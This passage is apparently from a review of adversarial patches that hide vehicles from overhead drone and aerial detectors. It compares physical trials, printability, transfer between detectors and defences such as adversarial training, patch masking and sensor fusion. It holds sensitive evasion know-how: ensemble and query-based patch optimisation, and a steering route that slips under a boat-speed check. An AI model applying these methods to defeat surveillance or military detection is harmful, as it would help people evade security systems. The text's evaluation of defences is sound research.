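Few researchers have printed an optimised pattern, put it on or beside a full-size vehicle and filmed it from above. Du and colleagues did this in Adelaide and recorded large falls in their detector's scores. Hartnett and colleagues did so in the Mojave Desert but found no video frame in which a patch worked as intended. In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues reported extensive simulations and a small trial with model vehicles. The printed decals almost never worked in that trial.

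### The Adelaide trial

Du and colleagues tested their prints in the side street and car park where they had taken the photographs for the optimisation. The camera was about 40 metres above the street and 60 metres above the car park. They had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 model they had adapted to overhead views with COWC images. Its mAP on COWC was only 50 per cent, but it usually gave unpatched cars at the two sites an objectness score of about 0.9.

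The researchers printed the patterns on coated paper, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars at 25 frames a second. The table shows how much of each car's average objectness score remained with the pattern in place, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Place | Car | Pattern | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | 25% | 26% | 34% |
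| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | 29% | 20% | 29% |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Ground | 43% | – | – |
| Street, 40 m | White | Ground | 75% | – | – |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | 51% | – | – |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | 75% | – | – |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | – | 21% | – |

Du and colleagues describe these reductions as 25 to 85 per cent, but the largest in their table is about 80 per cent, for the white car in the shade.

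With a roof patch, a car that normally scores 0.9 would average 0.18 to 0.31 in the street, well below the detection threshold of 0.5. The white car in the car park would still average about 0.67, so the detector would usually find it. In the car park, the patches affected the blue car most, but it was also the only one parked in shade, and it scored lower than the others even without a patch. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a car's colour from that of the light.

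Because the outdoor trial had no random or plain prints for comparison, the random patches in the digital tests are the best guide to how much a printed sheet might do without optimisation:

| Placement | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, ground | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

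All the figures are falls in objectness. The digital and outdoor measures average the scores differently, so small differences between them mean little.

The roof patches in the street were almost as effective printed as they were digitally. A random sheet would have had to work more than twice as well outdoors as it did digitally to lower the scores as much, so the optimised design probably made a real difference there. The evidence from the car park is much weaker. The scores of the grey and white cars fell by 49 and 25 per cent, no more than with random patches tested digitally in the same place, so covering part of the roof could explain both results.

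The ground strips outperformed the roof patch in digital tests but did worse outdoors. On cars parked in the sun, where the two designs can be compared directly, the roof patch reduced the detector's score to 25 and 29 per cent of its original value, while the strips reduced it to 43 and 75 per cent. On the white car, the strips lowered the score by only 25 per cent, close to the 22 per cent reduction from random strips in digital tests. Ground strips depend on accurate parking and a near-vertical view.

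The team printed only patterns optimised without simulated weather. In digital tests, roof patches optimised with simulated weather had been weaker even on ordinary images, by 11 points in the street and 2 in the car park.

The street results also depend on a short baseline, since Du and colleagues filmed just 526 frames there without patterns, about 21 seconds of video. If the cars' scores were unusually high or low in that footage, every street figure would shift. A baseline error is unlikely to explain falls of two thirds or more, but it could matter for the weaker results.

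### A second paper with the same outdoor data

Woo and Lee's digital tests of the same street, described above, came within 5 points of Du and colleagues' figures for both roof and ground patterns, whether optimised or random. The digital results are therefore repeatable, at least for this street and this type of detector.

Woo and Lee's outdoor results come from Du and colleagues' trial, not a second one. The caption of Woo and Lee's table credits Du and colleagues, and all eleven objectness ratios and the total number of frames at each place match theirs. This is easy to miss because parts of the text describe the filming as if it were new. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, cite Woo and Lee as an independent study that found a large gap between digital and physical results.

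The mistake matters because so few physical trials exist. The finding that roof patches work better than ground strips outdoors comes from one trial, which tested the strips on two parked cars in the sun. Woo and Lee tested their two-strip version only digitally.

### A failed trial in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep Wrangler on a property in Kern County, California, that had buildings, other vehicles and scattered trees. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres), and also filmed during some climbs and descents. The main patches were paper sheets 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. The team attached patches to the Jeep in some runs and laid them along its route in others.

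The team used four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the others were trained further on xView satellite images, COWC aerial photographs, or drone images of a Humvee in the California desert. None was trained on images from the test site. The team considered this realistic because many users would have to rely on a detector trained elsewhere.

Unlike Du and colleagues' attack, this one aimed to increase the detector's total error, which it could do by hiding real objects or creating false ones. The digital patches mostly created false objects, filling their own area with boxes. The table gives the digital results for the larger of two patch sizes, with recall averaged over several overlap requirements.

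| Detector's further training | AP, no patch | AP, random | AP, optimised | Recall, no patch | Recall, random | Recall, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | 5% | 3% | 2% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| COWC | 45% | 27% | 0% | 62% | 38% | 1% |
| Humvee images | 71% | 71% | 2% | 77% | 76% | 73% |

On the Humvee images, the patch sharply reduced average precision but barely reduced recall. The detector still found nearly every Humvee it had found before, but it also reported many false objects with high confidence. These images resemble the desert footage most closely of the three sets, so even a perfect print of this patch might not have hidden the Jeep.

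The patches had no apparent effect outdoors. The detectors drew no false boxes on them and still found the Jeep, although the xView model sometimes labeled it a haul truck. Hartnett and colleagues attached the patches to the Jeep so that they could test them against many different backgrounds. They note that someone trying to hide the Jeep would have little reason to use this kind of patch, since a working one would replace one box with several.

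They then looked for the cause. When they photographed the prints up close with a phone, the xView model drew many false boxes on them but none on a blank white wall, so the printed colours were accurate enough to work at short range. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, so the scenery was not the cause. But patches on the Jeep failed even in a phone photograph, which left scale and lighting as the main suspected causes.

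Scale is the more convincing of the two explanations. The printed xView patch was about 40 times too small. The one patch optimised at varying sizes was unlikely to work with such a large mismatch, because the program varied its size only between half and double.

The team concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated" and that such examples pose no immediate danger to overhead detection. But they cautioned that they had tried one attack method, trained each detector for only one to eight hours, and left out nearly all the random changes of view that help a pattern keep working outdoors. Their trial is good evidence that a patch designed for satellite images won't work when printed much smaller and filmed from a drone. It is much weaker evidence about patches designed to hide a car at the size the camera will see.

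Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND report for the US Department of Defense. The report appears to describe the same trial, but with a slightly different result. At about 100 feet, two of the detectors detected the patched Jeep as two objects instead of one. The effect disappeared above that height.

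The two accounts may define success differently, since a split box is an error but does not hide the vehicle. The loss of the effect with height is also consistent with the sheet's smaller size in the image. With a lens like the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, the sheet would span about 43 pixels from 100 feet and about 11 from 400 feet.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding something from distant military sensors could require patches at least as large as football fields. Distance alone does not justify patches that large, because a longer lens can compensate for the distance. A camera that records enough detail to detect a vehicle will also record a pattern covering the vehicle's roof, though perhaps only coarsely.

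They also calculate that an attack that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would still reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That is the average at 30 frames a second, but failures tend to come together, for example when a car turns or enters shade, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer and then be detected in several frames in a row. Even so, someone watching a video needs only occasional detections to follow a vehicle.

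### What a printer can reproduce

Printing changes a pattern's colours before a camera photographs it. Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their own printer could produce by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it, rather than relying on a standard list of printable colours.

The typical printed colour differed from the requested one by 14.4 units, on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1. One colour in twenty was off by about 25 units or more. Average colour intensity fell by 46 per cent, from 60.1 in the original chart to 32.7 in the printed one.

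The team then optimised two decals with the same settings but different available colours. The first could use colours spread evenly over the full digital range, and the second could use only colours from the measured chart. A typical colour in the first decal was 8 units from the nearest colour the printer could produce, so a print would not match the optimised design.

Restricting the attack to printable colours weakened it against some models but not others. The average success rate over three runs rose from 66 to 78 per cent against DeepLabv3, a segmentation model (one that marks vehicles pixel by pixel), but fell from 55 to 43 per cent against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that accepts a written description of the target. The restriction also made two of the four box-drawing detectors harder to fool.

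Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the printable colours helped because they were duller or fewer, which might push the program towards simpler designs. They tested this with eleven more sets of colours against SegFormer-B0, one of the two models used in the optimisation. Making the colours as vivid as the full digital range made little difference, and success rates showed no trend as the number of colours varied from 3 to 32. The choice of hues mattered more. Three sets with the same number of colours and similar lightness and intensity, but randomly chosen hues, had success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent. The team does not know why some hues work better, and ran each set only once.

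Together, the realism limits reduced the attack's success much more than the printer's colours did. With a decal 1.2 metres wide, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 4.2 per cent with no limits. It fell to 0.1 per cent when the decal also had to be coarse enough for the camera, have smooth areas of colour, use a small palette and stay close to an ordinary cargo design. The comparison does not show which limit had the largest effect.

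### Simulated decals against eleven models

Shrestha and colleagues used decals 2 metres wide in their main tests. They optimised the decals on 855 nearly vertical views of seven vehicles, using full knowledge of one detector, RetinaNet, and one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0. They then tested them on 2,534 views of three other vehicles, taken from heights of 19 to 63 metres at nadir angles of up to 70 degrees.

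The table gives attack success rates from one run of each decal for eight of the eleven models. The ordinary decal is the unoptimised cargo design at the same size.

| Model | Type | Ordinary decal | Optimised, full colour range | Optimised, printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (known to the attacker) | Detector | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
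| FCOS | Detector | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| SegFormer-B0 (known to the attacker) | Segmentation | 0.1% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 1.2% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 17.3% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Segmentation | 32.6% | 56.2% | 43.3% |

Optimising the patterns never improved their effect on the detectors by more than 2.6 percentage points. Lack of knowledge about the detectors cannot be the main reason, since the program used RetinaNet's weights and still gained less than 2 points against it. The detectors still drew boxes around most vehicles, with only slightly lower confidence.

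The gain of about 60 points against DeepLabv3 applies only to the 27 per cent of vehicles the model had found without a decal. Segmentation is also easier to disrupt in one respect, because an attack succeeded if the marked area no longer overlapped the vehicle well enough, even if the model still marked part of it. An attack on a detector had to remove the box or reduce the detector's confidence in it.

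On the box truck, a decal could help the model. SegFormer-B0 often missed part of the truck's large, plain roof, and almost anything placed there made the model mark more of the vehicle. A grey square improved the overlap in 96 per cent of views. The optimised decal also improved the overlap on average, but by less than the ordinary decal.

### One image or every image

Published pictures of attacks sometimes show a small patch eliminating detections far beyond its edges. To test whether a printable decal could do this, Shrestha and colleagues compared universal patterns, which have to work on many vehicles and views, with patterns fitted to a single image. They optimised a separate pattern for each of 24 images of the two pickups seen from nearly overhead.

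The table shows how much of the vehicle disappeared from SegFormer-B0's output, both in the area covered by the pattern and outside it. In "free" patterns, each pixel could be any colour.

| Pattern | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost under it | Vehicle pixels lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 42% | 25% | 3% |
| Universal, free | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| Single image, printable | 100% | 48% | 26% |
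| Single image, free | 100% | 48% | 47% |

A free pattern fitted to one image hid from the detector nearly half of the vehicle area it did not cover. Universal patterns hid mainly the area beneath them, where a plain covering would also have an effect. Even so, a free universal pattern succeeded in 27 per cent of cases over the full test, compared with 8 per cent for a grey square of the same size.

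Universal patterns were weak even on the vehicles used to optimise them, because the program had to find one compromise for all the vehicles and views. Another free universal pattern, from a shorter run, removed only 3.3 per cent of the uncovered vehicle pixels in the images used to optimise it, and 2.2 per cent in new ones.

Printed copies of the single-image patterns are unlikely to match these results. The program optimised and tested each pattern on the same picture, with no changes in light, angle or printed colour, whereas a real camera never records exactly the same image twice. The success rate is therefore an upper limit. An attacker might aim for something between the two extremes, such as one known car in one parking space under a camera with a predictable view. Shrestha and colleagues did not test that case.

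### Printed decals on model vehicles

The team printed the decal with measured colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each scene with and without it. They took the photos indoors and on a driveway, under three kinds of lighting, with the camera nearly overhead. They used each model's length to calculate the height from which a full-size vehicle would look the same size.

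Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph in these 21 pairs, with or without a decal. As calculated above, the decals' true success rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent if the pairs are independent.

That does not exclude the 12.1 per cent that the team gives as the simulated rate for nearly vertical views. If the true rate were 12.1 per cent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be:

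(1 − 0.121)^21 = 0.07

If each of the seven camera positions is instead counted as one trial, the chance rises to (1 − 0.121)^7, or about 40 per cent. The experiment was therefore far too small to show that printing had weakened the decal. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a useful test would need around 100 pairs.

The decal succeeded once, lowering the vehicle's score from 0.57 to 0.36 in one of the three pairs photographed from closer than the simulated range. A greater effect at close range would fit the simulations, but one success is very weak evidence for it.

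Scores fell by an average of 0.024 over the 21 pairs, but by only 0.003 when one camera position was excluded. The team could not test segmentation because SegFormer-B0 marked the undecorated vehicle accurately enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs. The physical trial therefore covered only the kind of model that the decal had hardly affected in simulation.

### Why the results differ

Height and scale can explain much of the difference between the Adelaide and Mojave results. In Adelaide, Du and colleagues optimised each pattern on photographs taken at the same place and height as the test, so the print appeared at about the size it was optimised for. The desert patches appeared at entirely the wrong size and were mostly photographed from 122 metres. The printed patches of Zhang, Zhang, Qi and colleagues, described above, worked at heights like those in Adelaide and largely failed near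 the height used in the desert.

One likely reason for the weak results of Shrestha and colleagues is that their decal had to work in a wide range of conditions. They tested it on unfamiliar vehicles, from a box truck to a pickup, and included steep angles that the optimisation had left out. Du and colleagues needed a pattern only for cars in one street or one car park, and the single-image tests suggest that this kind of specialisation can make an attack much stronger. Height does not explain the weak results, since Shrestha and colleagues simulated views from 19 to 63 metres with a larger pattern than the Adelaide roof patch.

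The detectors may matter just as much. Shrestha and colleagues trained theirs on images from the same simulated city as the test, while the Adelaide detector was trained on COWC, with no images of the test sites. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that rendered cars easily fooled detectors trained on real photographs, even when the paint was random. A detector working outside its training conditions may find ordinary cars with high confidence and still fail when a car looks slightly unusual. If so, the Adelaide result could be a better guide to detectors used in unfamiliar places than to those trained for the local scene, for which it could be a poor one.

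The studies also measured the patterns' effects differently. Du and colleagues averaged the fall in score, comparing patched cars with cars without patches. Shrestha and colleagues counted only vehicles whose scores dropped below a threshold, then subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal. The same pattern would look weaker by Shrestha's method, although the falls of two thirds or more on the Adelaide street would usually count as successes by either.

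Some failures may come from the optimisation itself. In one simulation, Shrestha and colleagues attacked a segmentation model built on the Swin Transformer, and the decal succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for the ordinary decal. The loss had risen during optimisation instead of falling. After the team changed the loss function and the way the program chose colours, the success rate rose to 5.9 per cent. Hartnett and colleagues did not try different optimisation settings, so part of their negative result could have a similar cause, although their patches did work digitally.

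## Transfer to unknown detectors, and defences

The Adelaide researchers computed their patterns using the detector's complete design and weights. Someone hiding a vehicle from an unfamiliar drone would have neither, so the pattern would have to transfer to an unknown detector. The drone's operator might also have prepared for such attacks.

### Why a pattern may not transfer

An optimised pattern interferes with the cues that one detector uses to recognise a vehicle, and it transfers to another detector only as far as it disturbs cues that both use. Detectors trained on similar photographs learn some of the same cues, such as the dark glass at each end of a car's roof, but they weigh them differently, and each also relies on cues of its own.

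Transfer also depends on the detector's design, since a pattern that lowers YOLOv3's objectness score may do little to a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian's team computed patches against ten detectors. The patches for four sizes of YOLOv5 looked alike, while those for Faster R-CNN and for a detector built on the Swin Transformer looked quite different.

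### Ten patches against ten detectors

The team pasted each patch digitally onto aircraft and tested it on all ten detectors, which gives the most complete evidence on transfer in aerial images. The control was a patch of random noise. The table shows how much average precision (AP) each detector kept, with its output on the original images set at 100 per cent. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. SSD is an early one-stage detector, and the letters after YOLOv5 mark its sizes, from n (smallest) to x (largest).

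| Detector | Random noise | Patch computed against this detector | Average of the nine other patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 6% | 26% |
| SSD | 76% | 25% | 38% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 33% | 47% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 59% | 72% |
| YOLOv5s | 95% | 64% | 74% |
| YOLOv5l | 97% | 72% | 80% |
| YOLOv5m | 96% | 74% | 80% |
| YOLOv5x | 97% | 74% | 81% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 74% | 83% |
| YOLOv5n | 95% | 84% | 80% |

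The paper's abstract reports drops in AP of up to 88 points for white-box attacks and 85 for black-box ones. Both figures are for YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model tested, and exclude the drop caused by noise. Transferred patches lowered AP by only 15 to 21 points more than noise did on the YOLOv5 models, and by 6 points on the Swin Transformer detector.

Transfer depended more on the target detector than on its similarity to the detector the patch was designed for. The patch computed against the Swin Transformer detector cut Faster R-CNN to 30 per cent, slightly lower than the patch computed against Faster R-CNN itself. A weak detector can therefore fail on a patch designed for a very different one.

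Some of the apparent resistance may come from poor optimisation. Seven of the nine transferred patches worked better on YOLOv5n than the patch computed against it, so a stronger white-box patch existed. The number of coloured elements also mattered. The Swin Transformer detector had 86 per cent AP against its own patch with 150 elements a side, but 74 per cent against a coarser patch with 50 a side.

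Patches beside the aircraft transferred better to the most resistant detectors. The Swin Transformer detector averaged 63 per cent with the nine transferred patches beside the aircraft, compared with 83 per cent when they lay on it. The team did not test noise beside the aircraft, so any bright square there may produce part of this effect. The patches also seem to lose this advantage when printed. In the later trial with 18 model aircraft, Lian and colleagues found that SSD's mean score was 0.93 with its own patch beside the aircraft and 0.25 with a patch on top.

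### Newer detectors

YOLOv8 is more recent than any of those ten. In *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) attacked it on the MAR20 aircraft images with patches meant to cause both missed aircraft and false detections. The average success rate was 79 per cent, and it stayed above 65 per cent when they moved patches between versions of YOLOv8. Those versions share most of their design, so this is an easy form of transfer.

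*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reused the Adelaide photographs and roof-patch method, and found much weaker transfer between less similar detectors. A patch computed against YOLOv3 lowered the mean score of a retrained YOLOv3 model from 0.96 to 0.36. The same patch lowered a small YOLO11 model's score only from 0.66 to 0.55, so the newer model would still have found most of the cars.

Evidence from other camera positions also suggests that adversarial patterns transfer easily within the YOLO family and less easily to other detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) covers pedestrians seen by cameras on poles and buildings. A patch computed against YOLOv5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time against YOLOv2, but patches from YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time against Faster R-CNN and 16 to 62 per cent against a transformer-based detector. A patch computed against the transformer-based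 detector succeeded about 74 per cent of the time against YOLO models. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports good transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, so the difficulty of transfer depends partly on the attack method.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tests adversarial patches on boats seen from the shore. Patches computed against one YOLO11 model hid 18 to 29 per cent of boats from a YOLO11 model of a different size, but only 5 to 8 per cent from a transformer-based detector. Each rate comes from 33 to 37 images, so the lower figures represent two or three boats.

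Transformer-based detectors can also be fooled, as the image-editing attack on ViTDet showed. In the altitude tests at 50 metres, a patch computed against YOLOv8 reduced DETR's performance more than one computed against DETR itself.

There is less evidence on open-vocabulary models, which accept a written description of the target. Shrestha and colleagues' decals barely affected detectors that draw boxes, but they gained 5 to 24 points over an ordinary decal against the segmentation model CLIPSeg, which the team had not used to optimise them. However, CLIPSeg was poor at the task even without a decal, and marked no vehicle accurately enough to count when given the prompt "a vehicle seen from above". No study of overhead imagery seems to have attacked an open-vocabulary model that draws boxes.

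### Attacking several detectors at once

An attacker can improve the odds by computing one pattern against several known detectors, an approach called an ensemble attack. If Lᵢ is the loss for detector i and wᵢ its weight:

ensemble loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Suppose detectors A and B both give a car a score of 0.9, and the pattern has room for only one of three motifs. The first lowers A's score by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged, the second does the reverse, and the third lowers both by 0.4. An attacker who minimises A's score alone would choose the first motif, which gives scores of 0.4 and 0.9. An attacker who minimises the average of the two scores would choose the third, which gives 0.5 and 0.5. The third motif is slightly weaker against A, but it acts on a cue that both detectors use and that an unknown detector may use too.

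*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue and Li, 2026) applies this method to street-level cameras and reports better transfer than earlier attacks in digital and real-world tests. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues attacked three detectors together, also to improve transfer. Shrestha and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues that uses altered copies of a single model instead of several different models. The attacker then doesn't have to find more detectors, but copies of one model probably share more weaknesses than separate designs do.

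### Searching with only the outputs

An attacker who can submit images to a detector does not need its weights. Tang and colleagues computed patches for aerial detectors by differential evolution, which keeps a collection of candidate patterns and combines them. If a, b and c are three candidates and F is a fixed step size:

new candidate = a + F × (b − c)

With F at 0.5, colour values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 give a new value of 0.5. The program pastes the new pattern into the test images and runs the detector. If the vehicles' scores fall, the new pattern replaces an old one, and the cycle repeats.

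The main drawback is the number of detector runs. A patch of 50 by 50 elements has 7,500 colour values, so testing a small change to each one separately would take 7,500 runs to find a single direction of improvement. White-box software gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

A black-box attack with a good search can still match white-box methods. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), which does not deal with aerial images, reports that its query-based patches lowered AP by 18 to 31 points more than the next-best black-box attack on five detectors, and outperformed Thys's white-box patches. A transformer-based detector was the most resistant to all the attacks.

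An attacker who cannot query the drone's own detector could run this search on a similar one, but the attack would again depend on transfer. An attacker with no detector has few effective options. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed for other kinds of model lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points. Adding image noise increased the drop to between 16 and 21 points, but the noise may have caused most of that drop, and there is no result for noise alone.

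### Training on patterned examples

The most direct defence is to show the detector patterned vehicles during training, labelled as vehicles. In full adversarial training, the software computes a new attack at each step and then adjusts the detector to resist it. If θ stands for the detector's weights, P for the pattern and L for the detector's error:

choose θ to minimise E[max over P of L(θ, P)]

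Every training step requires its own optimisation, so the method is slow. It can also be unstable, because each change to the weights makes the previous pattern outdated. Wang and colleagues tried it with the 780 training images of the Adelaide street and got poor results in every test. They cite earlier work in which a detector lost 36 per cent of its mAP on ordinary images.

Their own method, ARMOR, replaces the computed patterns with patches of random colours in the middle of each vehicle. It also blacks out everything outside the vehicles' boxes for part of the training, so the detector learns less from the surroundings. The last phase of training uses complete photographs again, because a detector trained only on blacked-out ones tends to report false objects in ordinary scenes. The method needs no labels beyond the boxes the defender already has.

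The table shows the average score of cars in 63 test images of the street. The transferred patch comes from a YOLOv3 model without local training. For the defence-aware patch, the attacker had full knowledge of the retrained detector.

| Training | Score, no patch | Score, transferred patch | Score, defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local photographs with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 95% |
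| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 92% |
| Blacked-out backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 30% |
| All phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 97% |

ARMOR kept the average score above the usual threshold of 0.5 even against this informed attacker. But starting the defence-aware optimisation from random colours instead of the transferred patch lowered the average to 0.48, so many cars would have gone undetected.

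The last column suggests a much simpler defence, which is to lower the detection threshold. With ordinary local training, the defence-aware patch reduced the average score to 0.14, yet AP was still 95 per cent. Nearly all the hidden cars must have scored higher than the false alarms, so an operator could have recovered most of them this way. ARMOR improved AP by only 2 points. These results may be specific to one street under a fixed camera, where the detector had learned the background well and seldom raised false alarms.

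ARMOR also helped with drone images of a car park. The defence-aware patch lowered the average score to 0.43 with ordinary local training and to 0.71 with ARMOR. With printed roof patches in the street, the averages were 0.38 without ARMOR and 0.75 with it. The printed patches were transferred, so nobody has shown that ARMOR withstands a printed patch designed to defeat it.

ARMOR reduced performance on sharp images without patches only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92. The drop was much larger under motion blur, which matters for a moving drone. Unpatched cars in blurred images averaged 0.95 with ordinary training but 0.65 with ARMOR. Each new site also needs several hundred labelled images, which a defender may not have time to collect in wartime.

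### Finding and masking the pattern

A defender can clean the image before detection without changing the detector. Software searches for areas that resemble a patch, then covers them or fills them in. Van Etten's patch finder, described earlier, could locate these areas, but a trained finder may miss designs unlike those in its training set.

PAD, one of the strongest masking methods, locates patches without training a model to find them. It compares areas of the image by how much information they share with their neighbours and by how they respond to compression. On the Adelaide street, PAD raised the average score under a transferred patch from 0.36 to 0.48, which was still below the threshold. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed both cars. The team suggests that smooth patches are hard to tell from ordinary clutter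 such as a building site.

Even perfect masking cannot restore the roof under the patch. It replaces the optimised pattern with a blank area, so at best the car would score roughly the same as one with a plain panel. That would still be a large gain against a small patch, but masking a texture that covers the whole vehicle would remove the vehicle from the image.

Other methods process the whole image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which worked well against patches of random colours. It did little against optimised patches, where the average score was 0.42, because attackers already make their patterns smooth enough to survive being photographed from a distance. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image and combines the detector's outputs. It can need thousands of detector runs per frame, and even a random patch reduced the average score to 0.46 with smoothing on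 this street.

Wang and colleagues tested these methods with a patch computed against the locally trained detector that the methods protect, and average scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. They did not adapt the patch to the masking, compression or smoothing step, so an attacker who included that step in the optimisation might lower the scores further.

Some defences guarantee mathematically that no patch below a certain size can hide an object. Wang and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker, one such defence for detectors, fails against several patches or large ones. In their review of attacks and defences, *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, Chen and Chu (2024) consider such proofs too slow for use in flight and better suited to checking images afterwards.

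### Combining detectors, views and frames

If a pattern transfers poorly, a second detector of a different design may find the vehicle that the first one missed. Chen and Chu describe a method by Lu and colleagues that averages the outputs of several detectors and needs no retraining. Running several detectors multiplies the computing load, which is a problem on a small aircraft. An attacker who knows which detectors are in use can also optimise a pattern against all of them, and Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' unrestricted texture hid most simulated cars from three detectors at once.

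Several frames give the detector several chances. If it finds a patterned car in a fraction p of frames, and the results are independent, its chance of finding the car at least once in n frames is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If video frames were independent, a car detected in only 20 per cent of them would have an 89 per cent chance of being detected at least once in ten frames. Successive frames are far from independent, so ten in a row may add little to the first. Frames from different directions should add more, because a flat roof pattern shrinks in a slanted view while the car's sides become visible. A texture covering the whole vehicle would make this defence less effective. Published aerial studies do not seem to have measured how many patterned vehicles missed in a single view would be detected by combining views.

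The closest test of a defence that checks detections over time is Reifschneider's work on boats, which compares the type of boat identified by camera with how it moves. A hostile craft may be disguised as a pleasure boat but head for a port unusually fast. In simulated attacks based on real ship tracks, a limit on closing speed flagged 94 to 95 per cent of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots. The full system, which also has a limit on speed in any direction, raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches and 12.3 per cent of those by pleasure boats.

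Reifschneider also simulated an attacker who knew about the check. A boat travelling at 20 knots but steering 60 degrees away from its target closes in at 20 × cos 60° = 10 knots, just under the limit of 10.9. The check flagged 28 of 103 such approaches. The attacker must take a longer route, which gives the defender more time, but a similar check would be no use against a parked car.

### Adding infrared or radar

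A pattern that fools an ordinary camera need not change the heat a vehicle gives off or the radar pulses it reflects. In 2023, Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, proposed combining three sensors according to the weather:

combined confidence = α × camera + β × infrared + γ × radar, where α + β + γ = 1

Cloud and rain, for example, reduce the weights of the camera and infrared sensor, so radar counts for more. If the combined confidence reaches 45 per cent, a person checks the image. The combined sensors reached this threshold in nine of ten simulated missions, compared with five for the camera alone, six for infrared and eight for radar.

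Chen and Chu's simulation contained no adversarial patterns. It represented an attack by drawing each sensor's confidence at random from a range of about 40 to 60 per cent, which shifted by less than 2 points with the weather. A single draw from that range has a 75 per cent chance of exceeding 45 per cent, while the average of three has a 93 per cent chance because averaging pulls the result towards the middle of the range. The gain therefore comes from arithmetic, and if the attack had lowered the range to 30 to 50 per cent, averaging would have cut the chance from 25 per cent to 7.

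A simpler rule that sent the image to a person if any one sensor reached 45 per cent would also have caught nine of the ten targets in their table. It would probably have raised more false alarms, which the simulation did not count. Chen and Chu also warn in their later review that human checks slow the whole process considerably.

Radar can also reveal objects that the camera misses. In the port defence that Reifschneider describes, a boat with a pattern that hides it from the camera still leaves a radar track, and a track with no matching camera detection raises an alarm. The check fails if the camera detects the boat but labels it harmless, which is why Reifschneider added the motion checks. None of the 420 patch attacks in that study produced a harmless label, but a physical disguise could.

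Detectors that merge visible and infrared images inside one network offer less protection than two independent sensors. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presented CamoShift, an attack on such detectors that places a patch resembling rust, dried mud or another ordinary surface on the vehicle and estimates how the patch would appear in infrared. It then shifts the vehicle slightly in the infrared image, so the two images no longer line up and the network combines the vehicle in one with the background in the other.

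The researchers computed the attack against a detector called COMO and tested it on three detectors, using drone images of vehicles. They counted the attack as successful if the detector found nothing at either the original or the shifted position.

| Detector | mAP, no attack | mAP, CamoShift | CamoShift success | Success of the earlier attack CDUPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMO (known to the attacker) | 88% | 22% | 64% | 55% |
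| YOLOv8 | 84% | 20% | 78% | 52% |
| C2Former | 91% | 19% | 87% | 57% |

The attack succeeded more often against the two detectors it had not used, so merging the sensors created a weakness that several designs share. Adversarial training cut the success rate on YOLOv8 from 78 to 52 per cent, while two methods of cleaning the input or the network's internal signals cut it by only 4 or 5 points. Zhu and colleagues do not report adapting the attack to these defences.

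A person on the ground could not carry out the whole attack, because the shift requires editing the infrared image. Zhu and colleagues justify the shift as a model of the mismatch between two cameras that record a moving scene at slightly different times, but an attacker cannot control that mismatch. In their tests on COMO, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44 per cent of the time without the shift and 60 per cent with it. They did not test the shift without a patch, so it may account for more than 16 points of the combined attack's success rate.

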